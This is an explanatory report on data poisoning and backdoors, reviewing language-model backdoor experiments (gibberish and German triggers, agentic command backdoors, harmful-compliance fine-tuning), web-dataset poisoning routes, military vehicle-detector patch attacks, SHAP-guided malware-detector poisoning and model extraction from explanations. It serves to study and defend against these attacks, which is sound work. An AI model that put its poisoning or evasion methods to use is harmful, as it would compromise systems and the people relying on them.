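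The backdoor tested was harmless and easy to measure. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Gibberish has high perplexity, and an increase of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested. With 100, the backdoor did not work reliably in any of them.

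The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. In Anthropic's published charts, its perplexity rose by about 240 with 250 documents, while the larger models' mostly rose by 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the results for the different model sizes were hard to tell apart.

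In a further experiment, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Phrases that only resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

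The one exception involved batches, the groups of examples that training processes before each adjustment to the parameters. When a batch contained a lot of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poison's effect depends on how many successive adjustments involve it.

The share of poisoned data decided the outcome for the simple classifier, but here the number of poisoned documents matters instead, probably because clean documents do not contain the trigger. They carry no information about what should follow it, so adding more of them does little to counteract the poison. When poisoning degrades a model generally, no trigger sets the poisoned data apart, and Halder and colleagues found that the share does matter in that case.

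The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise one of today's leading models. The largest model it tested was far smaller, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not establish that so few documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not put their models through realistic post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, though further training on clean text did weaken the German backdoor.

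The researchers could also place the documents in the training data themselves, which a real attacker cannot. Anthropic regards getting this access as the attacker's main difficulty, and notes that anyone sure of getting one web page into the data could make that page longer. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is more reassuring for a developer than for an armed force that buys a finished model and never sees the data.

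### What later experiments changed

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The poisoned text was meant to plant a harmful backdoor that would make the agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing.

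With 0.1% poison, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that appeared in the user's own request. The rate was 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest agent. This measure favors the attacker, because a prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. On standard tests after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

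The dose was far higher than in the gibberish experiment. Going by Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of their text is roughly 500,000 documents. When they used 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run with the rare string, and they did not try the more effective trigger at low doses. Still, 250 documents is clearly not a threshold that applies to every behaviour. Because all the models read the same amount of text, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

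Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

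The first network could have learned to associate the label 7 with either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, because the two always appeared together. The clean images ruled out the shapes and left only the patch. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a backdoor that made it answer in German. On their own, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect. Mixed with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, they made the model answer in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present. Twenty times as many poisoned examples without any clean ones did so at most 4% of the time.

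An attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data weakened the effect. But a developer who checks a suspect batch by training a trial model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then unknowingly create the backdoor by adding clean data.

### How poison gets into the data

Most of these experiments begin with the poison already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an outsider could put it there. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. Some of the addresses use domain names whose registration has lapsed, so anyone can buy those names and put up different pictures under the old captions. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images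 in either of two collections with hundreds of millions of pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten collections they examined.

Carlini and colleagues' second attack targeted Wikipedia, which copies its articles on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually reverse a malicious edit within minutes, but if an attacker makes the edit just before Wikipedia copies the article, the copy will still contain it. According to Souly and colleagues, this could have affected up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Carlini and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

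The researchers warned the maintainers, and six of the ten collections adopted integrity checks. These use a digital fingerprint of each picture to detect whether it has changed since it was listed. The checks also reject pictures that someone has merely resized, and they can't detect poisoning that happened before the maintainers listed the picture. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order or waiting until moderators have had time to reverse bad edits.

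Attackers can also add text to other people's web pages by posting public comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this text would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed developers' quality filters. Together, these figures imply that planted comments could reach the training data through 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of a typical training collection. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages. The estimate rests on one set of filters, and it may overlook protections against automated comments because the researchers posted nothing on live websites.

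Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of such comments by training models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a dose of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points, and larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more vulnerable. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning can shift a general preference but seldom changes a response tied to a trigger, though neither study tested this.

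Besides the open web, poisoned data can come from a system's users if it keeps learning from them while in service. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it, and extremists who manipulated Google's image search by submitting wrongly labelled pictures. Where the data are private, labellers and suppliers are the more obvious risk. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, but that few researchers have examined how practical this would be.

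A force can also acquire a backdoor with a pretrained model, even if all its own data are clean. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored US sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs, slightly better than one built from a clean US network. When the trigger appeared, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the one built from the clean network still scored 70.2%. A contractor who handles all of the training can also use model poisoning, which alters the model's parameters instead of the data.

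Many systems built on language models retrieve documents when they receive a question and add them to the model's input, so an attacker can influence the answers by planting a document in the collection. Hu and colleagues cite attacks of this kind on the stored documents and long-term memory of agents. These attacks do not change the model's parameters, so they are not data poisoning in the strict sense. They are also simpler to remedy, because deleting the planted document removes its influence on later answers. Deleting a poisoned photograph does not change a model that has already trained on it.

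## How exposed are military models to poisoning?

The experiments described so far poisoned models that read digits, road signs or web text. The best public test on military vehicles is *AutoDetect*, from the Dutch research institute TNO. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that find and label vehicles in photographs, then tried to detect the poisoned pictures. The attack had some success, but only when they corrupted so much of the data that a careful buyer would probably have noticed.

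### The TNO experiment

Armed forces publish few labelled photographs of their vehicles, so the researchers built a collection from public sources online. It contains 1,456 images with 2,438 vehicles labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. Most of the photographs were taken from the ground, with the vehicles filling much of the frame. In drone images, the vehicles would be shown from above and appear much smaller.

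The vehicle model in the earlier sections gives each photograph a single label. The TNO team used object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. An attacker can aim for more kinds of error with a detector, since it can also miss an object, put it in the wrong place or report one that is not there. The team further trained two ready-made detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on its own images.

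Another group had published the attack, called BadDet, in 2022. The poisoner pastes a small patterned square, or patch, into some of the training images and changes their labels to "military truck". A model that learns the link will label other vehicles as military trucks whenever the patch is in view. Liezenga and colleagues imagined an enemy printing the patch and fixing it to a tank or a building that the detector's camera will film. They thought this more plausible than altering images inside a military camera system, because the system's owner will have secured it against intruders.

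The team tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels a side, and several amounts of poisoned data. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the patch sizes. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or labels them wrongly.

| Model | Share of training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4 to 86.0 | 17.3% to 28.9% |
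| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0 to 75.1 | 35.0% to 52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9 to 92.2 | 5.2% to 10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9 to 86.1 | 17.3% to 39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6 to 76.7 | 37.1% to 49.5% |

The attack succeeded most often, 52.2% of the time, against YOLOv3 with 40% of the images poisoned and the largest patch. That model's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 without poison to 71.5, a drop that a buyer who tested it would see. With 20% poisoned, YOLOv10 lost only a few points on clean images, but the attack succeeded at most one time in ten. No setting gave the attacker both a high success rate and a model that still performed well on clean images. BadDet reported higher success rates on everyday pictures. With 30% poisoned, its attack succeeded 48.5% of the time on one standard collection and 75.7% on another, compared with at most 28.9% for the same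 detector on TNO's vehicles.

Even these modest success rates are hard to interpret, because the poisoned models also labelled many vehicles as trucks when there was no patch. Suppose a model calls 22 of 100 tanks trucks when the patch is present. If it calls 20 of the same tanks trucks without the patch, the patch accounts for only 2 of the 22 errors, yet the attack success rate is still 22%. Liezenga and colleagues found that such errors on clean images were often at least as common as the attack's successes. A model trained on many tanks labelled "truck" can learn to call tanks trucks whether or not the patch is present.

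The detailed figures mostly fit this explanation. For YOLOv10, at both the 20% and 30% doses, the patch size with the highest attack success also had the lowest score on clean images. The 52.2% result is the best sign of a real backdoor, because all eight other patch sizes at that dose had less success and seven of them lowered the clean score more. But that is one result out of 45, and success showed no clear pattern across patch sizes.

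The attack is also hard to carry out, because someone has to mislabel about a third of the collection, and one reviewer could look through all 1,456 images in a few days. The test was easier than battlefield conditions. The researchers added the patch digitally, in the same corner and at the same size in training and in testing, whereas a patch on a real tank looks smaller from farther away, tilts and gets muddy. They made the patch slightly transparent, partly to imitate changes in lighting, but did not photograph a printed one.

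Liezenga and colleagues still conclude that such attacks could threaten military detectors, since even a 17.3% success rate could cause trouble in an operation. They worry more that someone will adapt the stealthier attacks that already work on classifiers, such as clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct. Those need far less poison and would pass a manual check. The experiment is good evidence that one crude attack works poorly on one small collection, but it provides little evidence about what a better attack could do.

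### Why 30% of the images and 250 documents are hard to compare

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents, which made up at most 0.0035% of the training text. TNO's attack had to poison about 30% of the images to succeed more than 10% of the time. This difference may not mean that image models are thousands of times harder to poison.

The percentages are misleading because the TNO collection is so small. Thirty per cent of its 1,456 images is 437, and the team poisoned fewer than that because it set some images aside for testing. The two attacks therefore used similar numbers of poisoned items. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker would also have to supply 30% of a collection of a million images, which would be a very different task. To find out, the researchers would have had to keep the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones,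 as Souly and colleagues did with text.

The counts aren't directly comparable either. The attack on the language models succeeded if they produced gibberish after an exact phrase that occurred nowhere else, while the attack on the detectors succeeded if they labeled a clearly visible tank as a truck because of a small square in the corner of the picture. The language models were trained from scratch, but the detectors had already trained on everyday photographs before they went through the TNO images 30 times. A force that trains a vehicle detector on a few thousand images can't assume that the detector is safe if less than 30% of them are poisoned, or that 250 poisoned images would ruin it.

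### Finding the patches

The second half of the TNO study covers defence with AutoDetect, the team's detector, which examines only the data and needs no access to the model. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on everyday photographs, so it reconstructs ordinary scenes fairly well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and calculates the average reconstruction error at each position. It flags the image as suspect if the highest average error is much higher than the highest averages in a set of images known to be clean.

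The team measured performance by AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AutoDetect reached 0.941 on the military images and slightly more on two civilian collections. PAD, the best rival tested on the military images, reached 0.902 there but did much worse on the civilian collections. Methods that factories use to spot defective products did little or no better than guessing, probably because they rely on every picture looking nearly the same.

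AutoDetect works well only when the patch is at least as large as the window. On one of the civilian collections, its AUROC fell to 0.527 for patches of 15 pixels and 0.503 for patches of 10. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches matter, because they may be too small to poison a model. Yet in their tests with 30% poisoned, the 15-pixel patch was the most successful against YOLOv3 and the 10-pixel patch the most successful against YOLOv10. Those successes probably came mostly from the false labels, in which case the small patches may have had no effect, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

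A smaller window detects smaller patches, but overall results worsen once it shrinks to 10 pixels. The defender has to guess what size of patch the attacker will use. An attacker who learns the window size can choose a patch too small to be detected, so a force would do well to keep that setting secret.

The AUROC figure also comes from a test in which half the images were poisoned. Real poison may be much rarer, in which case most flagged images would be clean. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 238 poisoned images and nearly 5,000 clean ones. Someone would have to check them all by hand, and it might not be obvious what to look for.

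AutoDetect needs a small set of images that the defender knows are clean. For the military collection, 99 were enough, and one person can check that many in an afternoon. The team did not test whether removing the flagged images and retraining the model would remove the backdoor. A force that buys a finished model without receiving its training images cannot use AutoDetect.

### Radar and real vehicles

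In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) warns that poisoned data could make target-recognition models miss enemy forces, misclassify military equipment or mistake friendly troops for hostile ones. The warning covers both photographs and radar images, and its sources include *Attacking and Deceiving Military AI Systems*, a 2023 study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The memorandum gives no success rates for poisoning attacks on either kind of image.

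A radar backdoor would need a different trigger, because paint is nearly invisible to radar. The attacker would have to use something that changes the reflected signal, such as a piece of shaped metal. Shaya's experiments give some reason to think a network could learn such a trigger, because networks trained on radar images learned regularities in the ground that no one had intended to teach them. But their recognition of vehicles collapsed when the scene changed, so a backdoor learned from the same images might also fail in a new place.

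The US military has begun to test attacks on real machines through a DARPA programme called SABER. DARPA's *SABER* page justifies the programme on the grounds that attacks on AI are "theoretical" and "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA's announcement of the programme, adds that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled all the data and could see inside the model. TNO's digital patches are an example of such an attack.

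DARPA's SABER program is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the Pentagon could field within one to three years. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for companies that wanted to take part, each exercise lasts at least a week. The machines carry several kinds of sensor, and the attackers have to consider more than one at a time. The attackers' access to the target will vary between trials, from full to almost none, which should show how much an attacker gains from seeing inside a model.

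DARPA plans to test poisoned data pipelines. When one company asked whether the defending team would be sure to retrain its models on data that the red team had poisoned, DARPA replied that there were no guarantees. This is more realistic than most academic experiments, which begin with the poison already in place. DARPA also expects the red team to find its own way into the system, whether by hacking or by placing objects in the environment.

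DARPA told the companies to expect small models that classify what sensors detect, not generative ones such as chatbots, so SABER will not show how exposed the Pentagon's language models are. The programme looks for weaknesses and does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders.

DARPA set a proposal deadline of 6 May 2025 and planned 24 months of work, so the exercises should run until at least May 2027. The FAQ predates the contracts, and neither the announcement nor the programme page gives any results. Much of what SABER finds may never become public, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance or higher and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

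### Routes into a military model

An attack also needs a way into the data, and military models offer some routes that civilian ones do not.

The first weakness is that military training data is scarce. A company can collect millions of pictures of buses, but an army may have only a few dozen of an enemy's newest air-defence vehicle, so a few false ones form a large share. The shortage also leads developers to use public material. Liezenga and colleagues note that building military detectors without open datasets or ready-made models is very slow and sometimes impossible. They used public photographs and two public detectors in their own work.

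Hershkovitz is most concerned about ready-made models. Defence and intelligence agencies often take a public model and train it further on their own material, so a fault planted in the public version can end up in classified work without the attacker breaking into a classified network. One poisoned model could also reach many agencies at once. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor in a traffic-sign model can survive retraining, although retraining on Swedish signs weakened it considerably. But widely used models also get the most outside scrutiny, and the attacker cannot choose who downloads them.

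Contractors and labellers have better access to training data than any outsider. The TNO attack, which needs hundreds of false labels in one collection, is hard to imagine without help from someone who works on the data. Language models are trained in several rounds, each with its own data and often its own suppliers. Hershkovitz warns that those who adopt the finished model rarely recheck the whole chain.

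The poisoning route most specific to defence is through sensors. Much military data consists of recordings of the enemy, and the enemy decides what to show. The Indian Army's model of Pakistani radio traffic, for instance, learned from 26 years of Pakistani transmissions. Nobody has reported that Pakistan falsified any of them, but it could have done so without access to an Indian computer. Programs that detect network intruders are similarly exposed, since they learn partly from traffic that intruders send.

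Suppose an enemy paints the same symbol on all its trucks for a year, knowing that drones are filming. Analysts label the footage, and the vehicle model trains on it. When war comes, the enemy paints the symbol on its tanks. If the model has learned to rely on the symbol, it will classify them as trucks. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because they were all correct.

This would be difficult to do. The model can already recognize a truck by its shape, so training is unlikely to make it rely on the symbol as well. The enemy also cannot see whether the poisoning worked, and would have to risk real tanks without knowing. Camouflage is simpler. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting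 push*, 2026).

Intelligence analysts increasingly use language models that draw on public text, and hostile states write a good deal of it. Hershkovitz's main example is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that spreads manipulated content, including through Wikipedia in several languages. If developers later collect this material as training data, it could poison a model. A chatbot may also find it when searching for an answer, which doesn't change the model but can mislead the user just as badly.

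The network's existence does not prove that it has altered any model. Hershkovitz writes that its content "may" enter training data, and the memorandum's summary does not measure how much has. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the bias they had planted, which suggests that the network's effect could be small in models fine-tuned this way. Retrieval is the more immediate danger for an intelligence service, because a false article can influence an answer the day it appears.

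### Bad data without a poisoner

Two widely reported failures in 2026 involved AI, wrong information and the US military. Neither is known to involve poisoning, but both show how easily a military can make mistakes without enemy interference.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their anonymous sources were four people familiar with the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation.

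Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's findings, reports that an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii gave a chatbot the intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Readers took it for ordinary intelligence, and only the later check revealed that AI had helped to write it.

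CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. None of the accounts mentions an adversary, planted text or tampering with the model. The simplest explanation is that a chatbot made an ordinary mistake and the format of the report hid it. But the accounts do not explain why the chatbot made the mistake, and outsiders cannot investigate without knowing which system it was. The incident also shows how text planted on the open web could pass through a chatbot and reach a boarding party.

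The second, far worse failure came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, when a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Military Times, citing Iranian and UN officials, reports that at least 168 people died, including over 100 children younger than 12. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated it from the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016.

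Military Times, citing people briefed on the early findings, reports that the US military took its target coordinates from outdated material supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The newspaper stresses that the available reporting does not show that AI chose the school as a target.

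Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, former military officials blamed people and stale records, not AI. Bloomberg later obtained details of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, which Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises. Officials involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly the Maven system, and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The Pentagon has not released the full inquiry. These positions are largely compatible, since the record was wrong and people trusted Maven to catch an error that Palantir says it was not responsible for catching.

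The failure at Minab came from an outdated database entry that Maven received as an input. Nobody has suggested that an opponent put it there, or that a model had learned anything false. Correcting the entry would have removed the error, whereas a poisoned model can keep making the wrong decision after someone has corrected every record, because the fault is in its parameters.

Poisoning, unlike a failure to update records, is also deliberate. The attacker chooses the error and, with a backdoor, when it happens. But an enemy who wanted to cause a disaster like Minab would not need to poison a model. Altering one entry in the right database could be enough, and might look just like neglect. A force that checks the source and age of its information protects itself against both stale records and deliberate tampering.

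### The warnings and the public record

Hershkovitz describes data poisoning as "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and advises agencies to assume that some of it will occur. The memorandum supports this with four cases, none of which is an attack on a military system. Two are the Pravda network and Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that learned abuse from its users. The other two are demonstrations by researchers, one on Wikipedia and web image collections and one on models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Carlini and colleagues, who did the first, knew of no actual attack.

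Some of the military examples should also be read with care. To illustrate poisoning, Hershkovitz describes researchers who made a model misread a stop sign by putting a sticker on it, but the cited paper is about evasion, and nobody had tampered with the model's training. Evasion and poisoning call for different defences, and inspecting the training data would not stop the sticker attack.

Other parts of the warning are persuasive even though no actual case supports them. A poisoned model for supplies or maintenance might order slightly too few spare parts for years, and the losses would look like ordinary drift. A poisoned model that classifies objects in orbit could be wrong for months because the objects are hard to inspect. Attacks on these models would be the hardest to notice, which is a good reason to monitor them but also means that evidence may never appear.

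Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues were more sceptical in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written for RAND, an American research organisation. They examined attacks meant to hide objects from the Pentagon's AI and found many of them infeasible in practice, because the attacker would need to know too much and had no workable way to deliver them. They also pointed to proven methods of concealment that do not exploit AI. Because they studied only attacks that hide objects, their finding does not rule out a dishonest supplier poisoning a model before delivery. It is also four years old, and armed forces now use far more AI, much of it built on public models that anyone can study.

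RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British foreign ministry, considers what would follow if attacks on military AI succeeded. It warns that they could undermine strategic stability, the condition in which rival states see little reason to strike first, and examines their effects on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. The Chinese ship incident lends the warning some support, since a single false report nearly led to a confrontation between two nuclear powers. If investigators had suspected a third country of planting the error, they would have had to decide whom to blame with a chatbot's output as their main evidence. The study does not show how likely such an attack is.

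The warnings rest mostly on civilian experiments and on the routes into military data. The public record contains no confirmed poisoning of a military model in use, but this is weak evidence of safety. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, so a few deliberate errors would be hard to distinguish from the accidental ones. A backdoor causes no errors until its trigger appears. A state that found one in its own targeting model would have strong reasons to keep it secret, as would the state that put it there.

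## How can an attacker use a model's explanations?

The explanations that inspectors want when they suspect a model has been poisoned may also help the attacker. They can show which features are most worth poisoning and reveal the model's parameters or training data. An attacker who has tampered with a model can also make its explanations look innocent. Researchers have demonstrated all of this on civilian models, but when an attack has a high success rate, the explanations are not always the reason.

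### Choosing what to poison

The best evidence that explanations can guide a poisoner comes from malware detection. Companies that sell malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for training. They get many of these files from threat feeds, services where anyone can upload a suspicious file. A feed runs each file through several existing antivirus programs and labels it based on their results, so an attacker can easily add files but has little control over their labels.

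In *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by poisoning only harmless programs. The attacker gives these programs an unusual combination of properties, such as a certain file size and a certain number of web addresses, and uploads them. The antivirus programs correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on them learns to treat the combination as a sign of a harmless file. The attacker then adds the same combination to malware as a trigger, and the detector lets it through.

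Most of the experiments used EMBER, a public collection that describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. The training set contained 600,000 files, half of them malicious, so poisoning 1% meant 6,000 files. The researchers chose a few features using SHAP scores, which show how strongly each feature and value pushes the detector towards "harmless" or "malicious". One version of the attack took the most influential features and gave them values for which the detector had little evidence, so that a few thousand poisoned files could determine what it learned about those values. A stealthier version copied combinations of features and values already found in harmless programs.

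The researchers attacked two malware detectors, one built from decision trees and the other a neural network. In the table, success means the detector passed malware it would have caught without the poisoning. The version of the attack differs between rows.

| Detector | Features the attacker could change | Features in the trigger | Source of the SHAP scores | Success with 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
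| Decision trees | Any | 8 | The detector itself | 97% |
| Decision trees | Any | 16 | A substitute model | About 82% |
| Neural network | Any | 16 | The detector itself | 89% |
| Decision trees | 17 | 17 | The detector itself | 44% |
| Neural network | 17 | 17 | The detector itself | 59% |
| Decision trees | 17 | 17 | Queries to the detector | 55% |

With 0.25% of the training data poisoned, the eight-feature trigger still succeeded 69% of the time against the decision trees. Their accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

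The lower rates in the table are more realistic because an attacker must keep the edited program working, and the researchers' editing tool could safely change only 17 features. When they tried it on 100 malware samples, fewer than half ended up with the trigger in place and their malicious behaviour intact. The attack also worked on other file types. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, a PDF malware detector missed about 79% of the malware that carried the trigger. With 2% poisoned, an Android detector missed about 57%.

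Poisoning even 1% of the training data may be hard outside the laboratory. If a company trains on ten million files, an attacker would have to get 100,000 poisoned ones into the training set. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share when they planted backdoors in language models, but this may not hold for malware detectors. Some versions of the attack on the neural network became weaker as the researchers added more poisoned files.

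Severi and colleagues report no attack made without explanations, so their results do not show how much SHAP helped. The closest comparison is in *XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022), which considers a cloud service that returns a SHAP explanation with every verdict. The researchers scrambled the explanations by swapping some of the top-ranked features with somewhat lower-ranked ones, and ran a similar attack on the decision trees with 1% of the files poisoned. The success rate fell from 77.8% to 10.2% when the attacker relied on the scrambled explanations.

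Accurate explanations clearly helped this attacker. But an attacker misled by false explanations may do worse than one who has no explanations and chooses features another way. The test also favoured the defender, because the number of top features that could be scrambled always matched the number in the attacker's trigger, which a real defender would not know.

A more basic limit of scrambling or withholding explanations is that an attacker can often produce them independently. Severi and colleagues' attacker could train a substitute detector and compute SHAP scores on that. Having only a fifth of the training data made a difference of about 4 percentage points. The attacker could also estimate the scores by sending the real detector many altered files and recording how it classified them, which took a lot of computing time but worked about as well as direct access. All these attackers knew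 which features the detector used, so a force that keeps its feature list secret would be harder to attack this way.

The researchers' defences had mixed results. The most successful one looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest. Against the less stealthy attacks, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files along with 11,000 to 15,000 harmless ones, and the detectors again caught more than 99% of the malware with the trigger. It worked this well only when restricted to the 32 most important features, so knowing which features matter helped the defender as well as the attacker. With all 2,351 features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

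Against the stealthier attack, the same defence found only about 200 of the 6,000 poisoned files. But when that attack was limited to the 17 editable features, it succeeded 15% to 17% of the time. In this test, the attacker had to choose between a trigger that worked well and one that was hard to find. Poisoning more files might change this, but it would also give the defender more to find.

Cyber defence is the military use closest to this experiment. Anyone can upload a file to a public threat feed, whereas an enemy cannot upload photographs to the collection on which an air force trains its vehicle model. A force that buys a commercial malware detector takes on the risks of the feeds used to train it. The attack needs no false labels and no accomplice at the supplier, and the enemy controls the malware that will later carry the trigger. The US Army's research laboratory paid for part of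 Severi and colleagues' work, but they did not test a military detector. A force that trains on files from its own networks would give outsiders fewer ways to poison the training data.

### Copying a model from its explanations

Some explanations reveal so much about a model that an attacker can rebuild it. The simplest example is a linear model, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds a constant:

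score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

One common explanation is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of d weights, so an attacker can read all the weights from one explanation and then use the accompanying score to calculate the constant b. An attacker who sees only scores gets one equation per query and must solve for d + 1 unknowns, so copying the model takes d + 1 well-chosen queries.

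The additive model in the earlier SHAP example shows the difference between copying a model from its scores and from its gradients. Its score for "tank" is 0.1, plus 0.5 for a turret and 0.3 for tracks. An attacker who sees only scores needs three pictures to copy it, for instance one with neither feature, one with only the turret and one with only the tracks. With gradients, one picture is enough. This saving is small, but it grows with the number of inputs. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a one-layer model that reads 784-pixel images and has no constant term. Copying it takes 784 predictions or one gradient.

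Many neural networks behave like a patchwork of linear models. In a simple network with one layer of h units, the gradient stays the same across a whole region of possible inputs, then jumps at a boundary where one unit switches on or off. An attacker can work out that unit's parameters from the size of the jump. Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of gradient queries needed to copy such a network grows roughly as h × log h, regardless of the number of input features. With predictions alone, the number of queries grows at least as fast as d × h, where d is the number of input features.

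They then tried larger networks, for which they had no such proof. Copying a small network that reads handwritten digits to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. On everyday pictures, the same design took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 prediction queries. For two larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used one of these larger designs to copy the other.

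An attacker needs fewer queries with gradients partly because each answer contains more information. A gradient for a digit image contains 784 numbers, whereas a prediction contains ten. Limiting the number of queries therefore protects a model less if it returns gradients. Some explanation tools smooth the gradients to make a clearer picture for people, but this made practically no difference to the attack.

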